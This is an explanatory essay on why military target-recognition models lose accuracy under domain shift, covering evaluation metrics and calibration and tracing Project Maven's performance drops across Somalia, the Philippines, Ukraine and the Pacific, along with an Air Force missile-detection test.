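# Why military target recognition fails in new regions and with new sensors, and how average accuracy hides it

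## What target recognition models do and how they are scored

Target recognition means finding an object in sensor data, such as a photograph or a radar image, and assigning it to a class such as tank, truck or ship. It is called automatic when software does the whole job and aided when software makes suggestions and a person decides. Armed forces use it to sort aerial and satellite pictures, to alert camera operators to possible targets and, in some weapons, to select what to strike. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes MAGE, a US Air Force programme then still in development, which runs detection models on imagery for intelligence analysts.

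Current systems mostly learn from labelled examples. Those examples come from particular places, sensors, viewing angles and seasons, and a model often does much worse when any of these changes. This difference between training and use is called domain shift. Test results can hide this drop in performance because they are usually given as a single accuracy figure for all the test images, and that figure depends on which images are in the test set as well as on the model.

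### From labelled images to a report

A target recognition dataset is a set of images in which people have marked every object of interest, usually with a rectangle, and named its class. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) uses single frames from a US Army collection of thermal videos shot in a desert. The one-minute videos show vehicles driving in circles at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres, by day and by night. *YOLOatr* includes four of these vehicles: a T-72 tank, a wheeled armoured vehicle, a sports utility vehicle (SUV) and a pickup truck.

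The model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, about seven million in this case. During training, a program feeds in a frame, compares the output with the marked rectangle and class, computes a penalty for the difference, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Safdar and colleagues went through their training frames 100 times. A standard penalty for the class is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the right answer is "tank", a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. The procedure doesn't specify features such as turrets or tracks, so the model comes to rely on whatever pixel patterns lower the penalty on the training images, and these may include the ground under the vehicle.

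The model takes in an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the system drops every rectangle that scores below it. YOLOatr does all this in one pass, in 4.5 milliseconds per image on its developers' hardware. Older radar systems split the work into stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic design to Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, in 1993. A prescreening stage discards the parts of a large scene that clearly hold no target, a discrimination stage separates real targets from natural clutter in the remaining patches, and a classification stage names the vehicle. A tank that the prescreener discards never reaches the classifier, so the whole system can perform poorly even when the classifier scores well on its own. According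 to the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the output is a report on the targets located, which the operator may see as graphics drawn over the image.

The confidence score needs some care. Many classifiers produce a raw score $s_c$ for each class $c$ and convert the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to 1 over the classes on the list. If the list holds only tanks, personnel carriers and trucks, and the image shows an ambulance, the classifier still divides all of its probability among those three classes, and may assign nearly all of it to one. Calibration is a separate property. A calibrated classifier is right nine times in ten when it assigns a probability of 0.9, and only testing can show whether a classifier is calibrated.

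Jules Hurst, in a collection from the Modern War Institute (2025) at West Point, writes that an initial capability requires thousands of hand-labelled images. Hurst adds that these should match the images the model will process in operation in resolution, perspective and part of the spectrum, and calls finding such data the hardest task in building an algorithm. Matching images may not exist for an adversary's vehicles in a country where nobody has yet flown the sensor.

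### Detecting, classifying and identifying

Target recognition covers tasks of quite different difficulty. Russell Lombardo describes the three usual levels as "There's something out there", "It's a tank" and "It's a T72 tank". The US Army has a finer scale. Self, Miller and Dixon (2005), in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets, Urban Operations*, define detection as the decision that an object or place deserves a closer look, for instance with more magnification or another sensor. Classification then separates a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one, or a human from an animal. Recognition separates a tank from a personnel carrier, and identification gives the model, such as a T-80. Machine-learning researchers use "classification" for all levels after detection, and the level at which a given model works depends on the classes in its training labels.

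Self and colleagues state that none of these levels establishes whose side the vehicle is on. They also warn that the scale does not fit people. Telling a rifle from a rake depends on image detail, but deciding that someone is a combatant takes a combination of clothing, objects, posture and knowledge of the situation.

Each finer level requires more detail in the image. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) traces the standard rule of thumb to John Johnson's 1958 work, which related an observer's success to the number of cycles (pairs of one dark and one light bar) that the sensor could resolve across the target. In the modified Army version that Leachtenauer reproduces, a human observer needs about 1 cycle across the vehicle's smaller dimension to detect it, 4 to recognise its type and 6.4 to identify the model. Each cycle takes at least two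 pixels, so the minimums are roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels. A trained model may have different thresholds, but it cannot use detail that the image lacks. A modest increase in distance can therefore prevent it from identifying a vehicle that it can still detect.

Scores from different levels are not comparable either. In *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models*, Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort radar images of civilian vehicles in Dayton, Ohio, into ten classes, and it got 33.3% right. When they counted sedans, SUVs, pickups and vans as one class of light vehicles, the same model scored 52.2%. Part of that gain comes from the merged class being easier to guess. Four in ten of the test images show a light vehicle, so answering "light vehicle" every time would score 40%.

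### What each sensor records

A daylight camera records sunlight reflected from surfaces, so its images show colour, texture and shadow. Most of computer vision was developed on images of this kind. Paint, mud, netting and snow all change how a vehicle looks in them, and darkness or cloud can hide it completely.

Thermal infrared cameras mostly record heat that objects give off, which is why they work at night. The same truck looks different with a hot engine than with a cold one. Its contrast with the ground also varies with the weather and the hour, and is sometimes low. In tests by Safdar and colleagues, a model first trained on ordinary colour photographs did slightly worse than one trained from scratch on the thermal frames.

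Drones usually carry one of these two cameras, so drone video differs from other imagery mainly in how it is collected. The angle and distance change from second to second, motion blurs the frames, and vehicles pass behind trees. Video also makes a dataset look larger than it is, because one minute at 30 frames per second yields 1,800 images, most of them nearly identical to the frames around them.

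Satellites image a tank from hundreds of kilometres above, so its roof and turret are visible but its wheels hardly are, and it covers few pixels. A T-72's hull is about 7 metres long, so it spans about 23 pixels if each pixel covers 0.3 metres of ground, but only two or three if each covers 3 metres. Among the public radar collections that Zhou and colleagues list, the ones devoted to vehicles come from aircraft or simulation and have a resolution of 0.1 to 0.3 metres. The ship collections come from satellites and are mostly far coarser.

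Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) supplies its own illumination. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, it sends out pulses of energy at wavelengths of centimetres to a metre, which pass through cloud, and records how much energy comes back. At a wavelength of about 5 centimetres, a satellite would normally need an impractically long antenna, about 4,250 metres, to resolve 10 metres on the ground. SAR instead combines the echoes it collects at many points along its path to achieve the resolution of a much longer antenna.

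A SAR image can look like a black-and-white photograph, but its brightness shows how much of the radar pulse returns to the sensor. Flat ground deflects the pulse away and looks dark, while metal corners reflect it straight back and look bright. Tall objects appear to lean towards the sensor, and a grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole image. Zhou and colleagues note that even a small change in the compass direction of the view, or in the depression angle (how steeply the sensor looks down), can change which points on a vehicle return the strongest echoes. The same tank may therefore appear as a different arrangement of bright spots when it is turned slightly.

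The data behind the Dayton experiment contain optical and radar crops of the same vehicles, which allows a direct comparison. In the version used for the *NTIRE 2021 Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge* (2021), the optical crops measure 31 by 31 pixels and the radar crops about 55 by 55. The optical crops are smaller but show the vehicles clearly, while speckle obscures much of the radar crops. Hirsch and colleagues took DINOv3, a vision model that Meta trained on 1.7 billion images, and trained only a final layer on the radar crops. It classified 26.9% of the ten-class test correctly, where guessing would get 10%. This is weak evidence about the change of sensor alone, because they give no matching score for the optical crops and the radar task is hard in itself. It does suggest that training on a very large number of optical images is a poor substitute for training on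 radar.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the model gives the right answer. A confusion matrix shows where the wrong answers went, with one row for each true class and one column for each answer. Here is an invented one for 300 images:

| True class | Answer "tank" | Answer "carrier" | Answer "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank (100) | 80 | 15 | 5 |
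| Carrier (100) | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Truck (100) | 5 | 5 | 90 |

The 230 correct answers lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is 76.7%. Recall is the share of real objects of a class that the model finds. It is read along a row, and is 80% for tanks and 60% for carriers. Precision is the share of reports of a class that are correct, and is read down a column. The model answered "tank" 115 times and was right 80 times, so its precision for tanks is 69.6%. The accuracy figure does not show that the model labels three in ten carriers as tanks.

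With TP for correct reports of a class, FP for false reports of it and FN for real members that the model missed,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Safdar and colleagues include the formula for accuracy in their definition of precision, which is a reason to check what a paper has computed. Precision also depends on the base rate (how common the class is among everything the model looks at), so it can fall in a new place even if recall stays the same.

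Scoring a detector also requires a rule for whether its rectangle is in the right place. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's rectangle and the marked one, divided by the total area the two cover together. At a threshold of 50%, a rectangle of the right size just passes if it is shifted along its length by a third of that length. Plain accuracy works badly for detection because nobody can count all the places where a detector correctly reported nothing.

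To calculate average precision at 50% overlap (AP50), one sorts all reports of a class by confidence, works down the list, and notes the precision each time the model finds another real object. AP50 is the average of these precisions over all real objects, with missed objects counted as zero. Suppose a scene holds four tanks and the model makes five reports, of which the first, second and fourth in order of confidence are right. The precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the model misses the fourth tank, so AP50 is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 69%. Software packages differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve. Averaging AP50 over classes gives mean average precision (mAP) at 50% overlap.

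AP50 depends on the order of the confidence scores but not on their values, while a system in the field reports only detections that score above a fixed threshold. If every score drops by half in a new region, the order and therefore AP50 stay the same, yet the system may report almost nothing.

### Three kinds of shift

Each image $x$ has a correct label $y$. The images, the mix of classes, or the meaning of the labels can differ between training and use.

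When the images change, $p(x)$ changes but the correct label for any given image stays the same. The thermal videos are a clear example. Safdar and colleagues trained a detector on distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres, and it scored a mAP of 99.6% on other frames at those distances. At 3 kilometres, only half a kilometre beyond the farthest training distance and in the same collection of desert footage, mAP fell to 37.7%. The tank held up best, at 62.2%, and the researchers guess that its size and heat helped. The pickup fell to 16.3%, with a recall of 43.5% and a precision of 27.8%. The 99.6% is inflated because the collection has one clip per vehicle, distance and time of day, so those test frames come from the same clips as the training frames.

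A change in the class mix alters $p(y)$ but not how each class looks. A model might go from a front-line road, where most vehicles are military, to a city behind the front, where nearly all are cars. Each tank is as easy to recognise as before, but there are far more chances to mistake a car for one. The Dayton data contain such a shift, because sedans make up 80% of the training images while the test set has 77 images of every class.

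The meaning of a label can also change, which alters $p(y \mid x)$, so the same picture has a different correct label. If every T-72 in a training exercise played the enemy, its images may be labelled "hostile", which would be wrong for many of the T-72s in Ukraine, where both armies use them. Official definitions also change. Self and colleagues reprint the Army's definitions from about 1992, under which identifying a vehicle established its allegiance, alongside their own, under which it does not. In Leachtenauer's table, detection means that the target is a military vehicle, but Self and colleagues explicitly drop that assumption. The correct label for the same image can therefore differ between two datasets with the same column headings.

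The right repair depends on which of these has changed. If only the mix has changed, and the new mix can be estimated, adjusting thresholds or reweighting scores may recover much of the lost accuracy without any new images. Changed images usually require training data from the new conditions, and changed meanings require new labels. A move to a new theatre tends to involve all three changes at once, and a drop in accuracy does not by itself show which of them caused it.

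### How the test mix sets the overall score

Suppose a test set of $N$ images divides into subgroups, such as desert and snow, with $n_k$ images in subgroup $k$ and accuracy $a_k$ on them. The number of right answers is the sum of $n_k a_k$, so the aggregate accuracy is

$$A = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, a_k$$

It is an average of the subgroup accuracies, each weighted by its subgroup's share of the test.

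Suppose a model is tested on 900 desert images, where it is right 95% of the time, and 100 snow images, where it is right 30% of the time. It gets 855 + 30 = 885 of the 1,000 images right, for a score of 88.5%. In a theatre where 80% of the images show snow and the rest show desert, its score would be 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 30% = 43%, even though its accuracy on each type of terrain is unchanged.

Anyone who knew the two subgroup accuracies and could guess the coming share of snow images could have computed the 43% in advance, but the 88.5% alone is not enough. A model that is right 88.5% of the time in both settings would get the same overall score, and so would one that is right 98.3% of the time in the desert and never in snow. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst, distinguishes the three. It is 30% for the original model, 88.5% for the second and zero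 for the third. Like the average, it does not reflect conditions that the test left out. If the test had no snow images, the original model would score 95% on both measures.

The weights also influence which improvements developers pursue. Raising desert accuracy by 2 points increases the aggregate by 1.8 points, the same as raising snow accuracy by 18 points, and may well be easier.

Overall recall is likewise a weighted average of the subgroup recalls, with each subgroup weighted by its share of the real objects. For precision, the weights are shares of the reports, so they depend on what the model reports. Average precision is not a weighted average of subgroup scores, because it is calculated from a single ranking of the reports from all subgroups. Taking the mean over classes keeps a common class from outweighing a rare one, but each class score still combines results from all the regions,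 seasons and sensors in the test set.

The effect can reverse the ranking of two models. On the balanced Dayton test, the method of Hirsch and colleagues beats the unadapted DINOv3 by 33.3% to 26.9%. Their accuracies by class run from zero for flatbed trucks to 90% for pickups with trailers, and on sedans the new method scores 19.2% against DINOv3's 41.6%. Weighting the class accuracies by the training mix, in which four vehicles in five are sedans, gives about 20% for the new method and 36% for DINOv3. These reweighted figures are rough, since each class has only 77 test images, but the gap on sedans is large even for a sample of that size. The new method would probably be the worse choice on a street where most vehicles are sedans.

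## Project Maven in desert, jungle and snow

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to run computer vision on drone video, because US drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) supply the models. The models' detections now feed the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform from the software company Palantir on which soldiers review possible targets. The programme began over deserts and later moved to tropical forest, snow and open sea, so its history is a rough test of how fielded models perform in new surroundings. Most of the publicly available figures on the programme come from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg News, who published a history of it in 2026.

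### First use over Somalia

Maven's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in real wars. According to Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Cukor reasoned that AI would improve, and soldiers would come to trust it, only if they used it before it was reliable. The models' first serious test was therefore their first use, at a base in Somalia in late 2017.

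Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people. The detections flickered because the model assessed each video frame separately, and an object whose confidence score is near the reporting threshold can pass in one frame and fail in the next. At 30 frames per second, a model that finds a truck in 80% of frames misses it in about six frames every second. The software also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

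Maven then sent someone who had experience watching drone feeds to help the analysts adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book.

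That statement is about precision, and it seems to conflict with an earlier, more favorable number. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Both could be true. Suppose a feed shows 100 people and vehicles, and the model finds 80 of them but also reports 100 things that aren't there. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 80/180, or 44%. A commander would need to know both recall and precision, and neither account gives both.

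Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Manson told The Wire China that the models eventually became good enough in desert conditions, but she gave the publication no desert score, so the size of the later drops is uncertain. Testing at home wasn't always demanding. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the first of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its targeting methods. In late 2020 the teams used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open at Fort Liberty, the Corps' own base in North Carolina. An exercise like that can show that the images, software and soldiers are properly connected, but it includes very little of the variety found abroad.

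### From sand to forest

When the team tried its models in the Philippines, "they couldn't recognize anything", Manson told The Wire China, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. She attributes this to the largely green background and the different objects.

Over a desert, a model may be able to detect vehicles as dark, compact shapes on pale, fairly even ground. Forest is dark and textured, so the same pattern no longer distinguishes vehicles from their surroundings, and leaves hide parts of them. The model might miss a truck or mistake a gap in the trees for one. This is the usual mechanism rather than a finding about Maven, since Manson doesn't describe which error was more common in the Philippines.

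A model can misidentify unfamiliar objects even in terrain it was trained on. It may recognize a new type of truck if the truck looks enough like those in its training data, but a model with no class for outrigger boats cannot label one correctly.

Footage of known vehicles in forest would help the model handle the new background, but new objects need new labels and possibly new classes. Manson doesn't report separate scores for known and unknown objects, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed.

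### Ukraine in the first weeks

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the 18th Airborne Corps had soldiers in Europe within 48 hours. Maven had begun training models on satellite images two years earlier. Manson says that everything trained in the desert or the Philippines quickly failed in Ukraine, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%.

In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes models that nobody had adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. America's opponents in Somalia and Afghanistan had few tanks, so footage from those wars would have contained few examples of them.

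Snow changes how both the ground and the objects on it look. It covers roofs, softens outlines and hides tracks, and when it melts the same field turns to mud. A person may easily spot a dark tank on a white field, but a desert training set gives a model no examples of that pattern. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study of the 18th Airborne Corps, offers some separate evidence that weather matters. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm's performance degrade as the weather shifted, and had worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed a loss of accuracy. That safeguard works better against false alarms than against misses, because the screen shows no sign of a missed tank.

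Manson says that the models also couldn't tell tanks without turrets from intact ones, which made them useless for battle damage assessment, or establishing what a strike has destroyed. Losing a turret changes a tank's appearance in satellite images considerably, but the labels matter too. If labellers marked every hull as "tank", reporting a burnt-out hull as a tank would be correct according to the training labels, even though the tank had already been destroyed. The army using the model might then strike the same wreck twice or overestimate the enemy's strength. More images of intact tanks wouldn't solve this. Labellers would need a separate class for wrecks, and most examples appear only after the fighting has started.

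### Retraining during a war

To improve recognition, the Americans first collected more satellite imagery, including pictures of the long line of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv. They then called vendors, including Microsoft and AWS, and asked for better algorithms, sometimes overnight. Manson told The Wire China that scores "started to come back up", but she didn't say how far.

New images must be labelled before a model can be retrained on them, and labelling had been a problem for Maven from the start. The team first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes wrote expletives on the images out of boredom. Commercial firms then did the work with varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

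A tank column supplies many training examples in one pass, but they come from the same few roads and weeks, and the tanks stand in similar positions. Similar repetition inflated the best score of Safdar and colleagues' thermal-video detector. A model retrained on the column might recognise the next column and still miss a lone tank under trees. Manson gives no separate scores for the two situations.

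Even overnight retraining is only the last step of a longer process. According to Kraus, the Corps was frequently passing "points of interest" (locations of possible targets) to the Ukrainians by May, after resolving some early technical difficulties. It shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. Russian forces had already left the Kyiv region in early April. These dates suggest that the system reached its regular pace after the first major battle was over. They don't measure how long the retraining took, because some sharing began before May and accuracy wasn't the only difficulty.

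A delay of this length would matter more in a war that moves faster at the start. For the 2026 war with Iran, Manson relays US Central Command figures of 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, about 6,000 in the first ten days and more than 12,000 by early April. A model that needed ten days to adapt to such a theatre would have performed at its worst while roughly half of those targets were being struck.

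### Chinese ships and a wet lens

In 2023 the military started a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels and train models on them, trying to collect the data before a possible war over Taiwan. By the summer of 2025 the team could show General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model recognising a Chinese destroyer.

The demonstration is weak evidence of the model's reliability. Manson told The Wire China that the model "got so good" that the team showed it to Caine, but she told Bateman that the algorithms could "sometimes" recognise the destroyer. A commander needs to know what share of destroyers the model recognises in rain, at dusk and from the stern, and one successful demonstration can't establish that. Manson also says that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data.

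One reason is that the sensor changed as well as the targets. The project took models used to find things like tanks in satellite images and tried to develop versions for drones in the air and on the water. Satellite images show a ship's deck, while a camera on a small boat films the ship's side, low on the horizon, as the boat pitches. Some of these boats have only one camera, and Manson reports that ocean spray on the lens could interrupt tracking of a vessel.

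Tracking works by linking detections from one frame to the next. A drop of water on the lens breaks that link by blurring or covering the same part of the picture over many frames. When the ship reappears, the software has to work out whether it is the same ship. Training on thousands more pictures of destroyers would do little to fix this. Wet-lens images might help where some of the ship is still visible, but Manson suggests the simpler remedy of using several lenses, which would make the boat less vulnerable.

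Some drone makers had their own computer vision and told the military that they didn't need Maven's. As Manson understands it, the makers' models were trained on far less data. A drone in the Pacific could therefore carry a model that wasn't trained on the images collected in 2023.

Manson's sources argue that errors matter less at sea, because a miss hits water rather than the civilians it would hit in a city. They say that once commercial ships have had time to leave an area, the software would only need to detect that something is there. This argument in effect relies on the base rate. If nine in ten vessels in the area are hostile, a system that reports every vessel as hostile has a precision of 90% without recognising anything. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the other vessels have left. Such a system offers no protection to a fishing boat that has stayed or an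 American ship that has entered the area, and Manson notes the need for care with one's own vessels.

### What the percentages measure

The most widely quoted scores come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. It adds that the training data emphasise deserts and that the success rate drops elsewhere, but doesn't say by how much. A third figure, under 30%, is often quoted alongside these as the score in snow, but Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* gives it for desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can abruptly change the landscape. Snow fits Manson's account of Ukraine better, but a figure reported for such different climates is weak evidence. Manson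 also wrote the Bloomberg report, so her 2026 figures don't independently confirm it.

None of these accounts defines accuracy. In the same interview, Manson speaks of "accuracy" in the Philippines and "detection scores" in Ukraine, which may be different measures. If a score of 20% is recall, the model misses four tanks in five. If it is precision, four reports in five are false and overwhelm the analysts, though the model may be finding nearly every tank. The score could also be the share of detected vehicles that the model names correctly, in which case it might have no trouble finding them. The overall 60% also depends on the mix of terrain in the test images, which none of these accounts gives.

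The human score is hard to interpret too. Manson says that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline, which is hard to reconcile with a figure as precise as 84%. The Corps may have measured its analysts later, on its own task. A fair comparison would test humans and algorithms on the same images, with the same definition of a correct answer.

Maven's developers reasonably object to the comparison with human analysts, because algorithms can search far more territory. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, quotes a Maxar executive who estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the satellite company's images. Suppose analysts can view a random 1% of the images and find 84% of the objects in them. They would find 0.84% of all objects, while a model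 that scans every image with a recall of only 20% would find 20%. Real analysts look where they expect targets, so the true gap is smaller, but even a badly degraded model could help a great deal if people have time to check its reports. They may not check carefully, however. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The figures also come from different models and sensors. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development and testing, in which several vendors sometimes worked on the same task. The Somali detections came from drone video, while the Ukrainian work relied heavily on satellite images. Domain shift is still the best explanation for the drops, since performance fell after the moves and rose again with local data in Ukraine, but how much of each drop came from the terrain is unknown.

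Secrecy prevents a better answer. The programme is exempt from freedom-of-information requests and its budget is classified, and Kraus wonders whether Manson sometimes received a curated view. Officials who wanted to flatter the programme are unlikely to have invented its failures, although describing early failures makes the later recovery more impressive. Probasco left out the system's details because it is in operational use, but she reports that a contractor, the MORSE Corporation, tested it continuously, so the government may well have scores by terrain and weather.

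The public claims from 2026 are mostly about speed. CSIS writes that performance has "improved dramatically" since Probasco's study, but the gain it cites from that study is in staffing, with about 20 people matching the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. Those daily figures don't measure how often the targets are wrong, and one strike in the Iran war hit a school in the city of Minab. Much of Iran is arid, so the campaign there was probably an easier test of Maven's vision models than a winter war in Europe would be.

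### The case that adoption is the obstacle

Shelby Pierson, formerly the NGA's director for analysis, draws a much more favourable lesson from Maven. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) argues that computer vision is mature and that the main barriers are institutional. Classification rules keep developers from the images they need, analysts take pride in finding things by eye, and approval procedures freeze a model once someone signs it off. She wants automated detection to become the default and manual scanning to require a justification.

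Her case is strongest for the two functions she puts first: change detection, which compares a new image with earlier ones of the same place, and persistent monitoring, which follows objects over time. Both help an analyst decide where to look, and the analyst can dismiss a false alarm with a glance. There is so much imagery that even a mediocre detector can be well worth having for this work.

Pierson sets a much higher standard when the output supports targeting. She writes that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but that the difference between a T-72 and a T-90 can have operational, legal and escalation consequences. She accepts that models trained on fixed datasets can quickly become obsolete, and that someone must validate targeting-grade outputs "across sensors, conditions, and time". She also calls for shared facilities to test models on difficult cases, on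 images without targets and on different sensors. Her position on targeting is therefore consistent with the failures Manson describes.

It is harder to accept her claim that foundation models, which learn from very large and varied datasets, already let systems generalise across sensors and environments with fewer labels. She cites an essay by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and the Pentagon's own AI strategy, but gives no test score. DINOv3's weak result on radar crops of civilian vehicles is at least a reason not to assume the claim is true.

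Misses also matter more when software looks at the images first. People who scan all the images may find a tank that the software overlooked. If they look only where the software has reported something, a recall of 20% in snow means that four tanks in five go unseen. Automated detection is a reasonable default where someone has measured recall in that terrain and season, but it would have been a bad one in the Philippines and in Ukraine in February 2022.

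Pierson is right, though, that institutions and accuracy are closely connected. A developer who can't see classified images of a new region can't retrain for it, and a frozen model keeps making the same errors until the freeze ends. Ukraine recovered some of its lost performance through the kind of rapid updating she recommends. However, each update produces a different model, and retraining on snow can lower accuracy on sand. Accrediting only the original version would not catch this, so every overnight update would need a quick test under both old and new conditions.

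## The Air Force missile test

The public accounts of Maven give accuracy scores but not the models' confidence in their wrong answers. In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff, said that an experimental target recognition program was right about 25% of the time but about 90% confident.

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported Simpson's remarks. The program first performed well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then performed badly at finding several missiles in data from another sensor with a near-vertical view. Simpson found the program's misplaced confidence more worrying than its low accuracy. He blamed the training data but still wanted the Air Force to pursue AI for detecting targets.

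### What the two figures leave open

The 90% was the program's own confidence, not an earlier test score. Defense One gives no score for the first sensor, so the size of the drop is unknown. It also doesn't name the model or report how many images the test contained.

The 25% is also undefined. It is probably the share of the program's answers that were correct, since Simpson called the program "confidently wrong". If it were recall, the share of actual missiles that the program found, nine in ten of the missiles it reported could still have been real, and its confidence would have been justified.

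The test also does not show what caused the failure, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. A different sensor may record other wavelengths or less detail. A near-vertical view shows the top of a launcher instead of its side, and controlled measurements confirm that a change of angle alone can lower accuracy. The number of objects can matter too, because many detectors delete heavily overlapping rectangles to avoid reporting one object twice, and may therefore delete the rectangle around one of two missiles parked side by side. Any one of these changes could have caused most of the failure, or their combined effect could have been much worse than that of each change alone.

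Later retellings altered the facts. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changed the weapon to a surface-to-air missile, perhaps because Defense One also mentions how hard those are to photograph. It also used the term "90% confidence interval", which means a range around an estimate, not a model's confidence in its answer. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test with a second sensor, not performance in the field.

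### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the model's $N$ answers into bins by confidence. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers, with an average confidence of $\text{conf}_b$ and a share $\text{acc}_b$ of right answers, then

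$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

The table shows a hypothetical model that gives 100 answers on data from a familiar sensor and 100 on data from a new one, with the same confidence scores both times.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right, familiar sensor | Right, new sensor | Gap, new sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 2 | 40 points |
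| 80% | 10 | 8 | 3 | 50 points |
| 95% | 80 | 76 | 20 | 70 points |

The model's average confidence is 90% on both sensors. On the familiar sensor, it is right 90 times out of 100, confidence matches accuracy in every bin, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. On the new sensor, it is right 25 times out of 100, and ECE is (10 × 40 + 10 × 50 + 80 × 70)/100 = 65 percentage points.

Simpson's two numbers give only a minimum for the ECE of the real test. ECE is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, which can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. If the program's average confidence was 90% and 25% of the same answers were right, its ECE was at least 65 percentage points, however the bins are drawn.

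ECE can hide a subgroup's failures, just as aggregate accuracy can. Suppose a model always reports 90% confidence, and is right every time in desert but only 80% of the time in forest. On a test split evenly between the two, it is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But in forest it makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies.

### Why confidence stays high

Ordinary training does not make a model less confident about unfamiliar images. The penalty for a training image keeps falling as the probability the model gives the right class approaches 1, so training keeps raising confidence even after the model classifies every training image correctly.

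With two classes, the probability of the higher-scoring class is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between the two scores. A difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Suppose a model's score for "missile" rises with the length of a bright, straight edge. Seen from above, a pipeline may have an edge twice as long as that of any missile in the training images. If that doubles the difference to 4.4, the model calls the pipeline a missile with 98.8% confidence. The formula only compares the two scores, so the confidence doesn't measure how much the image resembles the training data.

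Overconfidence is common even when conditions don't change. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found it in many image classifiers on familiar kinds of images, and showed that a simple correction called temperature scaling often removed most of it. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number $T$ before converting the scores into probabilities. Developers choose $T$ using labelled images kept out of training. With $T = 2$, the difference of 2.2 becomes 1.1 and the confidence falls from 90% to 75%.

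Temperature scaling is much less reliable when the images change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on photographs with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage. Accuracy and calibration both got worse, and a temperature chosen on clean images didn't prevent this. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better on the damaged images than the other methods they tried.

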